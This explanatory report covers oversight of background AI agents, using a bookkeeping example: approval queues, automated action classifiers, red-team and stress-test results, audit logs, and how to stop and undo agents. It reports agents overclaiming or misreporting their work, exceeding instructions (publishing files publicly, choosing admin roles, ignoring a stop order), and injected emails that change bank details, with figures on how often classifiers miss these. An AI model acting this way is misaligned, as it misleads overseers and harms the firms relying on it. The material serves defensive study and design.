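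The owner might also easily miss an important item in a long plan, such as "update supplier records" in twelfth place, and approve it with the rest. A plan written before the agent has read the morning's mail can't include an account number the agent hasn't found yet. The accounts@ agent could therefore submit a weekly list of payments to known accounts and a separate card for each change of bank details. The software would also have to check that later actions match what the owner approved, because otherwise her approval could cover almost anything.

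### While the owner is away

A person at a keyboard can answer a request within seconds, but the owner of accounts@ may be away for days. If the agent produces ten approval cards a day, she will find 50 after a working week away. Anthropic's testers performed worst when they had seen that many, and she would also be rushing to clear the backlog.

Sorting the queue by deadline and possible harm would let the owner deal with the important cards while she is still alert. Tom's Guide suggests having a dot send urgent decisions immediately and combine routine updates into a daily summary. That reduces interruptions, but someone still has to answer the urgent cards when the owner is away. She should name a deputy to do this before she leaves and limit what the deputy can approve.

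Every card also needs an expiry time that suits the action. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a dot notices that its user is working through dinner, suggests two meals, and waits for approval before ordering. That request is useless by the end of the evening, while a change of bank details can wait for a day or two. Under PromptQL's guide, requests that expire unanswered count as rejected, so old ones don't fill the queue.

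Treating silence as a refusal can also cost money. Suppose Northgate Paper charges a $40 late fee on its $8,400 invoice. If the firm would lose the whole amount by paying the wrong account, paying without an answer makes financial sense only when the chance of that mistake is below 40 / 8,440, or about 0.5%. An account that has already received 26 correct payments may well meet that standard, but one that arrived in this morning's email does not. The owner's silence isn't a decision, because she may be asleep or may never have seen the card, but she can approve the payment to the old account in advance with a standing permission.

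The agent could make the same request again after a card expires. If it did this every day, the owner might eventually approve the change just to stop the requests. A new card should therefore show how many times the request has expired or been refused, and the agent shouldn't be able to resubmit a refused change without new evidence.

### Between the approval and the action

An approval can also be based on outdated information. Suppose the agent prepares a payment at 8:20 a.m., the supplier sends a corrected invoice for a smaller amount at 11:00 a.m., and the owner approves the payment at 2:05 p.m. The approval card still shows the original amount, so the agent would pay too much even though it followed her decision exactly.

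Just before carrying out an approved action, the software should compare the current record with the version on the card. It should also confirm that the amount and account in the tool call are the ones the owner saw, and that she still has authority to approve them. If anything has changed, it should cancel the approval and create a new card. An approval should also expire if the action doesn't run soon enough. Otherwise a payment the owner approved on Monday might go out on Friday, when a broken bank connection starts working again.

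The supplier's corrected invoice may be in the mailbox but not yet in the ledger, so the software also has to check for new messages. This gives outsiders another chance to influence the action. The firm can limit the danger by letting a new message stop a payment but never release one. A malicious sender could then still delay the firm's payments, but that would cost less than sending the money to a thief.

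A delay after approval leaves time to correct mistakes. If the software holds each approved email for ten minutes, the owner can stop one that she approved too quickly. The delay should count only working hours, since she can't stop an email while she is asleep. Before first paying a supplier's new bank account, the firm could wait two working days and notify the supplier through its old contact details, so that the supplier can object if it hasn't changed accounts. Sending something after a delay without anyone's approval, though, treats silence as consent.

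The agent also shouldn't record an action as complete just because someone approved it. OpenAI warns Wallet users that approving a payment doesn't necessarily mean the merchant has accepted the order, and tells them to look for the merchant's confirmation. The accounts@ agent should likewise wait for the bank's confirmation before it marks an invoice as paid.

### Why a person should still decide

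Even if people catch few dangerous commands, a firm still has a reason to ask for their approval, because some actions require consent. Duet needs the user's explicit consent before it shares private information such as health or financial details, though an instruction to send the information can count as consent. An automated check may correctly estimate that the user would agree, but she still hasn't agreed. The owner is entitled to decide whether the agent tells a customer why she is in hospital, even if the message would do no harm.

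She may also know things that aren't in any message. Northgate Paper's director might have told her about the new bank over lunch, or she might be withholding a payment because of a dispute. Tom's Guide gives the example of a dot that negotiates a lower internet bill and threatens to cancel the service, which its user may not want. Anthropic's study didn't test this kind of knowledge, because its commands were dangerous for any user. Anthropic argues that auto mode is safer for most users, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

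Some users prefer to write to their clients themselves. When Claude became able to send Gmail messages, TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* quoted one who feared that Claude would reveal his costs or another client's confidential work. Claude asks before sending by default, and on Team and Enterprise plans an administrator decides whether members can turn off this approval step.

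Approval also makes someone responsible. If $8,400 goes to a thief, the firm will want to know who agreed to the new account. Google logs both the agent's actions and the user's approvals, and OpenAI keeps a record of each purchase that a Wallet user authorises. But if the office manager approved the poor card, the record shows little more than her pressing a button. A firm that gives her 200 such cards a day can blame her for a mistake she had no realistic chance of catching. The firm has to give her time to phone suppliers if it wants to make her responsible for their bank details.

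## Automated checks before an action

A firm can use an automated check to decide on actions that nobody has time to review. The check is a model or program, separate from the agent, that allows or blocks each proposed action. It works at any hour without fatigue, but it can judge an action only by the information its designers give it.

The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic introduced it as a test feature in March 2026, according to *Fewer confirmation prompts*, and began making it the default in August. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Unattended scripted runs still start in manual mode, so a developer who wants the check for a background agent has to turn it on.

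### From fixed rules to a second model

Auto mode applies fixed rules first. Searches and file reads go ahead immediately because they can't change anything, and so do actions covered by a narrow permission from the user. Auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program, because they could let the most dangerous commands skip the check. Edits to files inside the user's project also go ahead unchecked. Anthropic reasons that programmers keep earlier versions of those files and can review the changes.

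All other actions, including operating system commands, web requests and calls to outside services, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each one. In the version Anthropic first described, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked in two stages. In the first stage, it decided immediately, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocked the action, the model received the same material again and reasoned about it before making a final decision. Most actions passed the first stage, so the slower second stage seldom ran.

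The classifier is instructed to judge what an action would really do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to assess the script's contents. More than 20 default rules cover actions such as irreversible deletion, sending data outside and switching off security features. Users can add rules and exceptions and name the systems they trust. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user authorises it, and a question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't authorise a fix.

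A separate program, which Anthropic calls a probe, scans web pages, files and other tool results before the agent reads them. If the content looks like a prompt injection, the probe adds a warning but still passes the content on. To succeed, an attack must therefore evade the probe or mislead the agent despite the warning, and then trigger an action that the classifier labels as what the user wanted.

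The classifier also checks work when the agent hands it to a helper agent, because the helper would treat the agent's instruction as if the user had written it. The classifier reviews the helper's actions at the end, but by then it can only attach a warning to the results.

### What the classifier doesn't receive

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. Anthropic withholds the explanations because an agent that has wrongly decided that a file is its own might make a convincing case for its mistake. It withholds the results because hostile text usually arrives in them. If a thief's email persuades the accounts@ agent to send the customer list to a stranger, the classifier can block the message without receiving the email, since the owner never asked the agent to send the list.

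Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on real examples of agents exceeding their instructions when the input included explanations and results. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the classifier can't check where a detail came from. When an agent cancels a job by number, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented. At accounts@, it might receive the owner's instruction to keep supplier records up to date, followed by a tool call that changes Northgate Paper's bank account to the one ending in 9032. From those two texts alone, the change looks like routine work that the owner asked for. If she had also written that nobody may change bank details before phoning the supplier, the classifier would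 have a reason to block the change.

This design also relies on correct labels. If it used the group-chat labels that Zhao and colleagues found in OpenClaw, the check would receive a stranger's words labeled as the owner's instructions.

Even a complete command may not reveal its effects. For example, "make clean" runs instructions stored in a project file, so it may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *Shall We Approve?*, the paper that gives this example, tested several checks on 102 tasks in which an ordinary request ran a tool with hidden destructive code. Without a check, the agent caused harm in 71.6% of these tasks, compared with 62.7% with auto mode. On 682 other tasks, where carrying out a legitimate request carelessly would do damage, auto mode reduced the rate of harm from 19.7% to 14.8%. The researchers ran auto mode's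 classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rather than an Anthropic model, so the results are better evidence about the design than about the product.

The paper's own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated environment and records what changed. A model then judges those effects before the system keeps or undoes them. With Caper, harm fell to 7.8% on the tasks with hidden code and 6.7% on the others. Caper blocked only 1.0% of harmless tasks that looked identical to the dangerous ones, whereas the same model without the record of effects blocked 61.8%.

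A bookkeeping agent could try out a ledger edit on a copy in this way, but not an email or a payment, because those take effect outside the firm. A trial change to Northgate Paper's bank details would only show one account number replacing another, which is already visible in the tool call.

### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method without trying to get around the block. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a customer who found the explanations sensible and said that the agent had been drifting from his request, though companies tend to pick satisfied customers for such articles.

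Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, even if the user asks for them. These hard denials cover sending code or secrets to outside destinations, and firms can add their own. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. However, hard denials still depend on a model recognising that an action is forbidden, which isn't necessary when the agent has no tool for it.

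Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session. Without a limit, an agent could keep proposing variations until one got through. If a check misses one dangerous action in ten and its decisions are independent, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is about 27% for three attempts and 88% for 20. A real check would probably treat near-identical attempts alike, so these figures are more accurate for an agent that tries a different route each time.

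If no person is there to ask, the software ends the run. That prevents the blocked action, but a run that ends at three in the morning could leave half the day's invoices unprocessed, and three mistaken blocks in a row would have the same effect. For a background agent, it would be better to save the run's state and put the blocked action in the review queue of the owner, who might know that the action is fine. The agent could process unrelated invoices in the meantime.

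### Checks on messages and purchases

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) states that Duet's actions also go through the auto mode classifier. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* reports that the classifier decides on actions that don't need a person's approval. If those actions include changing a supplier's bank details, the classifier might be the only check on that change.

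Duet also has a separate classifier and set of safety instructions for sensitive data, because a message can be what the user requested and still reveal too much, such as the owner's hospital appointment. This check covers each outgoing message and, according to Pogorelec, uploads through the browser. It should always block passwords, government ID numbers, and full card and bank account numbers. It should also block health or financial details that the user hasn't agreed to share. After a block, Duet can remove the sensitive part and submit the new version for approval.

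Anthropic expects the check to miss some sensitive information and to stop some harmless messages during the preview. A similar check might have kept Shane Mac's bank balances out of his company's Slack. But Mac had asked for a summary of his finances, and Duet can treat an instruction to send information as consent, so the check would also have had to compare the actual audience with the one he intended. It would not catch a false account number in an incoming email, because it looks for private information in outgoing messages.

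OpenAI has given less detail about the separate check on its dots. TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil* mentions automated monitoring and restrictions meant to ensure that users approve major actions. After a user approves a purchase through ChatGPT Wallet, the payment network issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the dot nor the merchant receives the real number.

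The merchant's fraud system may then decline the order. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects some systems to refuse legitimate purchases by agents. Still, another company's fraud system can catch problems that the agent's maker missed. For accounts@, the bank runs a similar check by comparing the name on a payment with the name on the account.

### Anthropic's own evidence

Anthropic first tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

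| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With the reasoning step | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removed most of the needless blocks but let through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% is about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as broader permission than it was. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

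Suppose these rates held at accounts@, where the agent proposes ten actions a day that could do lasting harm and one in 1,000 of those is a serious error. In a year it would propose 3,650 such actions, including three or four serious errors. The check would block about three of the errors and about 15 harmless actions. Five out of six blocks would therefore be mistaken, and an owner who saw them all in her queue might start approving them without reviewing them.

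Anthropic later gave Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, two weeks to attack the classifier. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and sent Anthropic some that had succeeded. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo then tested the updated classifier, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never received. Among those attacks, it caught about half of the ones the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of the ones the earlier version had caught.

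Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes the attacks that Apollo had shared, so it may make the classifier look slightly better than it is. If the miss rate on the new attacks had also started at 12%, the two changes would have lowered it to about 8%. Anthropic warns that neither number estimates the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo wrote the attacks to find weaknesses.

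The improvement suggests how to check an action even when the classifier has no information about where the details come from. The facts that Anthropic added describe the state of the repository, and the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent for them. An accounting program could likewise report that the firm has never paid the account ending in 9032 and that nobody has recorded a phone call to the supplier.

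Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only those from users who had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

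These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in each mode. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 sessions with manual approval and 3,000 of 100,000 in auto mode, the same percentages would mean 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged or graded.

Users also chose the mode themselves. The customer in *Running auto mode in production* turns auto mode off for his most sensitive work on live systems and checks each call by hand. If many people do this, the manual sessions will contain more work where a mistake would be serious than the auto mode sessions.

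Three examples from inside Anthropic show the kind of action the classifier can stop. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and queued deletions that would have interrupted training on hundreds of specialised chips. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing information and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. An office agent could make similar mistakes, but Anthropic selected these examples and does not say how many comparable actions got through.

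As described earlier, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers, and no injection succeeded in Trajectory Labs' evaluation. Researchers have since reported successful injections against auto mode.

### An independent stress test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on requests with a clear purpose but an uncertain target or extent. They wrote 128 requests to delete old branches of code, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Some named the exact target, while others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". For each request, they defined in advance which items the agent could touch. They then examined all 253 of the agent's attempts to change something.

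| | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that the classifier checked | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions (81.0%). File edits account for 51 of those misses, because auto mode doesn't check edits within a project. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for removing a stored file, it often edited the list of files directly, without trying to evade the check.

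In the other 64 misses, the classifier checked the unsafe action and allowed it. It missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it checked and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% with no check.

The classifier was stricter about actions on live systems than about those in lower-risk settings, but not much more accurate. Misses fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while wrongly blocked actions rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. It also missed more unsafe actions when the request named a single target (94.4%) than when it covered a wide range (77.6%), although differences between the tasks explain part of that gap. A classifier may therefore miss a small, precise action such as a change to one supplier's bank details.

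The 81.0% is compatible with Anthropic's 17% because Anthropic used employees' real sessions, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. They also used a single agent model, imitation systems and a language model as judge, though a human agreed with the judge on 44 of 50 actions. Anthropic has changed the classifier since April, and Apollo's results suggest it has improved, but Apollo tested deliberate attacks, not unclear requests.

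The test's results deserve some weight for accounts@ because office instructions are often as vague as the ones it used. If a bookkeeping product copied the exemption for file edits and applied it to the firm's own ledger, the agent could replace a supplier's account number without any check. The exemption makes sense for program code because programmers can restore the code and usually review it before anyone uses it.

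### Similar models, hidden decisions and old instructions

A check should catch the mistakes the agent makes, but if both use the same or similar models, they may misread the same situations. Suppose a general test contains 1,000 dangerous actions, of which the check misses 100 and the agent would propose 100. If their errors are unrelated, the check will miss about ten of the agent's 100 proposals. If they tend to make the same errors, it might miss 60. A check that caught 90% of the dangerous actions in the test would then stop only 40% of those the agent proposed.

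Ji and colleagues' agent ran on Sonnet 4.6, the model that Anthropic had said it used for the classifier. Errors shared by the agent and classifier may therefore explain some of the misses, but the researchers didn't try another classifier. Withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier should help, since it then doesn't start from the agent's account of the situation. Using a model from another company might also help, but it isn't enough by itself. Wu and colleagues combined an agent from one developer with a classifier model from another, and harm remained common when neither could tell what a command would do.

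Users can find it hard to tell what the check is doing. Claude Code can print its default rules and gives a reason when it blocks an action, but an action the check allows by mistake looks like any other completed action. In Michael and Roesner's tests, Claude wrote an email draft without asking, and a model may have approved it without notifying the user. Anthropic can also change the classifier between versions, so an owner who tested it in April can't assume it will make the same decisions in December.

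The hardest problem for a background agent is working out what the user wants. A programmer has usually typed a request within the past hour, and the classifier can compare each action with it. The accounts@ agent may be working from a sentence the owner wrote in March, such as "keep supplier records up to date and pay everyone on time". If the check requires specific permission for each choice, it will block much of the agent's normal work. If it accepts the old sentence as permission for anything related, it will also allow the new bank account.

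Operators can't rely on the agent to notice that an instruction is too vague. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, 2026) reports that coding agents crossed at least one limit in 55.8–67.8% of runs on incomplete requests. The agents made much worse choices when the target was unclear, and they were hardly less willing to act when there were signs that an action could affect many things.

The check is easier to perform if the owner writes down what the agent may not do and updates her instructions when the work changes. A model has to guess much less with "Never change a supplier's bank details; give the office manager a task to phone them" than with a general instruction to keep records up to date. Since a model can still misapply a clear instruction, she would still be wise to have the accounting software refuse the change.

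## Audit records, stopping an agent and undoing its actions

Suppose the accounting software accepts the change anyway. On the 15th, the accounts@ agent pays $8,400 into the account ending in 9032, and a week later Northgate Paper asks where its money is. The owner has to find out who wanted the payment, what the agent had read, what it proposed, who or what allowed it, what the software did, and under which identity.

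The agent made the mistake on the 4th, when it replaced the supplier's account number. By the 15th, the payment looked normal because the invoice was genuine and the account matched the ledger. She can learn little from the payment alone, so she has to trace it back to the account change and then to the email.

### What the record has to contain

An audit record is a log, kept outside the agent's control, that lets the owner check what the agent did. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes one entry per action with eight fields: the proposed tool call, the checks on it, any human approval, the action that ran, its effects, the sources the agent used, the software versions, and any other agent that delegated the task. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) also includes the responsible principal and how many times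 the agent has used an approval.

| Question | Change of bank details on the 4th | Payment on the 15th |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted it? | The owner, through her instruction from March to keep supplier records up to date | The owner, through the same instruction, to pay everyone on time |
| What had the agent read? | An email from outside the firm, received at 8:12; the old ledger record | The invoice; the new ledger record, with a link to the entry for the 4th |
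| What did it propose? | Replace the account ending in 4471 with the one ending in 9032 | Pay $8,400 into the account ending in 9032 |
| What allowed it? | An automated check; nobody saw an approval card | A standing permission to pay Northgate Paper up to $9,000 a month, first use this month |
| What ran? | The same change, at 8:14 | The same payment, at 9:02 |
| Under which identity? | The accounts@ agent, for the owner | The accounts@ agent, for the owner |
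| What was the effect? | The ledger shows the new account | The bank accepted the payment and returned a reference number |
| Which software? | Versions of the model, the ledger connector and the check | Versions of the model and the bank connector |

The record keeps the proposed action separate from the action that ran because they can differ. The owner might have edited the amount, or a bad connection might have made the software send the payment twice. The number of times an approval was used matters because an agent that retries a step or resumes after a crash can carry out the approved action several times. If a person approved the action, the entry also needs their name and a copy of the approval card they saw.

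Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of the record because it varies between models, may contain private information, and may be something the provider's contract forbids customers to log. The record can therefore show that the agent had the email in its context when it proposed the new account number, but not that the email caused the proposal. An investigator could test whether it did by rerunning the step several times with and without the email.

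If the false number had reached the payment through a note in the agent's memory, a log of tool calls alone would show the payment but not where the number came from. Shah and Kathrotia compared types of log on 240 artificial runs, half of which contained a fault they had inserted, such as a dropped instruction or a reused approval. A log of tool calls revealed 16.7% of the faults. Their full record, which also covers what enters memory and what the software drops when it shortens the context, revealed 98.3%. It showed the step where the trouble began just as often, but in only 48.3% of the faulty runs when the links between each piece of text and its source were removed.

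The two researchers who designed the record also chose the faults, so it would probably work less well on failures nobody had planned. Entries averaged 524 bytes, so even ten entries for each of the agent's 200 daily actions would need only about a megabyte of storage a day, not counting the emails and documents they refer to.

### Answers that disappear with a borrowed identity

If the agent had worked through the owner's login, the accounting program and the bank would both have recorded the changes as hers. She may remember being on a plane at 8:14, but the entries would look the same if she had made the changes on her phone. If the agent had used a service account shared by three agents and a payroll script, the records would not show which of the four made the changes.

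Even when an agent has its own account, the records of which account acted and who made the request can be in different places. In Slack channels, Anthropic's agent Claude Tag acts through service accounts that an administrator sets up, and Anthropic says it does not act as the person who asked. An accounting program connected to it would presumably record Claude's account, while the session transcript on Anthropic's side would show which colleague made the request, so an investigator would need both.

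Google's Workspace Studio separates what recipients see from what the log records. Its attribution setting controls whether an action shows the flow's name or its owner's, including to people outside the firm. Google's *Manage flow attribution visibility (beta)* lists two exceptions: some Workspace apps always show the owner, and an action that the owner has reviewed may appear as the owner's whatever the setting. A supplier may therefore see no sign that an agent wrote an email, even if the owner spent only two seconds approving it.

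The setting doesn't change the audit log. According to Quinney (2026), in *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio*, the log always records that a flow acted and under whose authority. Google's *Workspace Studio log events* lists the fields. The "actor" is the owner's email address, so a search for the owner returns both her own actions and those of her flows. A separate field marks actions performed by an agent, and others identify the flow and the individual run.

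Another field reads "True" if a user approved the action and is otherwise blank, so a blank doesn't show whether anyone was asked to approve it. None of the listed fields holds the text the flow had read or the card the approver saw. The search covers the last seven days by default, so the owner would have to extend it to find a change from the 4th. When Google launched these controls in August, only newly created flows added their details to the logs of Gmail and Drive.

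### Why the agent's summary is not a record

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) show in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* why the owner shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of what happened. They gave 12 models five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, and asked them to report how they had done the review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file, even though reading a single line counted as opening a file.

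In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything. The tasks covered code and documents rather than bookkeeping, but an agent that says it has checked all 60 invoices is making the same kind of claim.

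Similar errors occur in real work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from programmers' sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. They also examined a separate set of claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, and most of these overstated success. In one case, the agent said it had repaired a database, but its new code discarded every command it was supposed to run. Resolving a challenged claim took 4.3 more messages from the user on average, and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that 10.3% of users' accounts of agent failures involved an agent misreporting its own actions, though a collection of failures can't show how common this is in ordinary use.

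Giving an agent an accurate log may not prevent false reports. *The Agent Knew* (2026) tested four fairly small open-weight models. When an agent broke a rule after reading the fact that ruled the action out, its report was false in 5% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. When agents asked for permission after acting, showing them the true log before they reported lowered the share of false reports only from 80% to 71%. Such violations were rare, at 2% to 13% of runs.

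The software that carries out the tool calls should therefore write the record, in storage that the agent can't change. This software sends the request to the bank and receives the answer, so it can record both accurately whatever the model later writes. It should also record failed attempts. Biometric Update's account of Vuppala's access request example describes a log entry for the refused call that shows the caller, the resource and the reason for the refusal. At accounts@, three refused attempts to change bank details would be a useful warning before any money moved.

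A program can then compare the agent's summary with the record. Yang and colleagues built one that scored 93% on a measure of how well it told faithful reports from unfaithful ones, about 13 points higher than a model simply asked to look for false claims. This check still depends on the record being complete.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of respondents asked for persistent information or audit logs, and 45.8% wanted a clearer view of what the agent had accessed. But 42.1% sometimes skipped or cut short their review of the agent's displayed reasoning because of time, tiredness or too much information. People would probably treat a long log the same way, so it needs to be easy to search. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues on artificial data, searches by field returned only relevant entries. When plain text searches were used to find the same information, about one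 result in 77 was relevant for one question and one in 13 for another.

### How a chain of entries reveals tampering

An employee who approved the wrong account, or a thief who has broken into the server, might want to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Each log entry contains a hash of the previous entry, which is a short code computed from that entry's text. Changing even one character of an entry changes its hash, so the hash no longer matches the copy stored in the next entry.

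If someone changes "9032" to "4471" in entry 500, the code of that entry no longer matches the copy in entry 501. Correcting the copy changes the code of entry 501, which no longer matches the copy in entry 502, so the forger has to rewrite every later entry. Somebody who controls the whole log can do that, or can delete the most recent entries. The firm needs to keep a recent code where the forger can't reach it, for example by sending one to its outside accountant every evening.

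Bindschaedler and colleagues publish these codes on a public blockchain so that two companies in a dispute don't have to agree on whom to trust. They think a hash chain is enough for an internal audit if it is kept in storage that nobody can overwrite. In their tests, the system detected every edited, deleted and reordered entry. But it can't show that every action was logged, and an attacker who takes over the machine can write false entries from then on.

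### Stopping the agent step by step

The owner has to stop the agent before the next payment. Telling it to stop may not work. Summer Yue's agent kept deleting email after she told it to stop. The software around the model first has to halt the run.

| Step | What it stops | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the run | The task in progress | Other runs and scheduled tasks |
| Cancel queued actions | Delayed emails, approved actions that haven't run, future payments | Payments the bank has already accepted |
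| Revoke tokens | New access to mail, the ledger and the payment system | Short-lived tokens that some services accept until they expire; browser sessions |
| End browser sessions | Work on websites where the agent is signed in | Saved passwords that allow a new login |
| Clear memory | Use of the false account number in later tasks | The same number in the ledger and in saved runs |

Stopping a single agent can be awkward. Before August, an administrator could stop one Workspace Studio flow only by sending its ID to Google's support staff, according to Google's *Stop a Workspace Studio flow as an admin*. The faster method turned off all of the user's flows. Google has since added a dashboard with a "Pause data access" command, which ends a flow's current runs and prevents future ones. Restricting a flow's access instead leaves it running, possibly with errors. According to the help page,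 the dashboard works only for new flows made by selected testers.

Removing an agent from a channel may not stop its scheduled work. Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion*, as it stood in August, states that Claude Tag stops responding in a Slack channel when someone removes it, but its scheduled routines still start and just can't post there. Channel routines set up by an employee also continue after the firm deactivates that person's Slack account, so an agent could still be following an office manager's instructions in December if she left in October.

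Revoking a token doesn't end a browser session, so a dot can stay signed in to a website. Infosecurity Magazine reported in June that OpenAI's option to sign out of ChatGPT on every device can take up to 30 minutes. The option doesn't cover sessions in other companies' apps. For accounts@, the owner should also end the session through the bank and change any password the agent could use to sign in again.

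Dealing with the agent's memory comes last because it is easy to overlook and the memory may be needed as evidence. Pogorelec reported that disconnecting an app from Claude Duet prevents new access but doesn't remove what Duet has already saved to memory. To remove that information, the user has to reset the memory or delete the account.

Text removed from a conversation may even leave traces on the server that runs the model. To save time, some servers keep a processed copy of a session's earlier text. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of open-weight models in which this copy changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the software had already removed the text from the conversation. Rebuilding the copy solved the problem every time. They expect the problem mainly in long sessions on servers that keep such copies after a step has been abandoned.

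The owner should copy the transcripts and memory before clearing anything. In Claude Tag, removing a channel's "scope" (its settings and access) deletes the transcripts, memory and routines for that channel, but Claude stays there and answers the next person who tags it. A firm that removed the scope after a wrong payment would lose the evidence without stopping the agent.

### Undoing what it did

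After stopping the agent, the owner can undo some of its actions, such as by restoring the old account number in the ledger, moving misfiled emails back or correcting a calendar entry. The record must contain the earlier values for her to do this. Rewinding the agent's saved state doesn't restore the ledger, but Shah and Kathrotia cite a system that also saves copies of files and running programs and could restore them.

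Other actions can only be compensated for, which means taking a new action to reduce the harm. The bank may be able to recall the $8,400, but if the thief has moved the money, the firm can only report the theft and try to recover its loss. It still owes Northgate Paper, perhaps with a late fee. The firm can cancel a mistaken order, possibly for a charge, and can correct a mistaken promise and apologize.

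Some actions allow neither. If the agent told two customers about the owner's hospital appointment, she can ask them to keep it private, but they will still know. Google's investigation tool lets administrators on some plans find messages and delete or quarantine them. This may help if an email has gone to the wrong colleagues, but it helps little once a customer outside the company has read it. For such actions, a delay before sending is more useful than any attempt at recovery afterwards.

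If the owner restarts the agent before correcting the ledger and the agent's memory, it may pay the wrong account again. She should first use the links in the record to find everything that depended on the false number, including other payments, confirmations to the supplier and notes for later tasks. Then she should check the results in the ledger and at the bank, because the agent's report may be wrong, as Ash's was about the deleted email.

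### Whose messages are in the log

A record detailed enough to explain the payment also contains other people's correspondence. Suppliers write to accounts@ about overdue debts, and employees may write about sick pay. Claude Tag's transcripts include messages from guests outside the firm, and Anthropic stores these messages as the firm's data. A reply that someone deletes in Slack stays in the transcript. According to Anthropic, as of early December there was no setting that let a firm delete the transcript of a single thread.

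Automatic deletion can remove evidence along with private messages. Enterprise customers can now have Claude Tag delete sessions after 30 days or more without activity, but they can't exempt individual channels. These deletions don't appear in the firm's audit log. Northgate Paper might not notice a missing payment until its accountant closes the quarter, and by then the transcript that would explain it could be gone.

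Shah and Kathrotia want to keep any text that led to a memory entry for as long as the entry exists. That helps an investigator, but keeping a note about a payment date could mean keeping a supplier's private email for years. A firm could reduce the problem by storing the short log entries separately from the full messages and deleting most messages sooner. It might keep messages that led to a payment or a change of bank details until nobody could reasonably dispute that payment or change.

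Encryption can also limit who reads the messages. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system encrypts each event with its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys. The protection fails if someone obtains the key from which the software derives the others. Shah and Kathrotia propose replacing some identifiers with codes that depend on a secret key. An ordinary hash of an account number would offer little protection, since someone could hash all likely numbers and look for a match.

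Large customers have objected more to who can read logs than to logs being kept. Anthropic began keeping prompts to and responses from its most capable models for 30 days, because some misuse is visible only across several sessions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that many regulated firms accepted the reason but couldn't use the models on those terms, because they would have had to rewrite contracts and notify their own customers.

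Under the new arrangement, the logs stay in the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's own keys. Automated systems still analyse the logs, but Anthropic's staff can't read them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes the public beta that followed in November, in which alerts contain neither prompts nor responses. The customer has to investigate the alerts, which is easier for a bank's security team than for a ten-person firm.

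### Who is responsible

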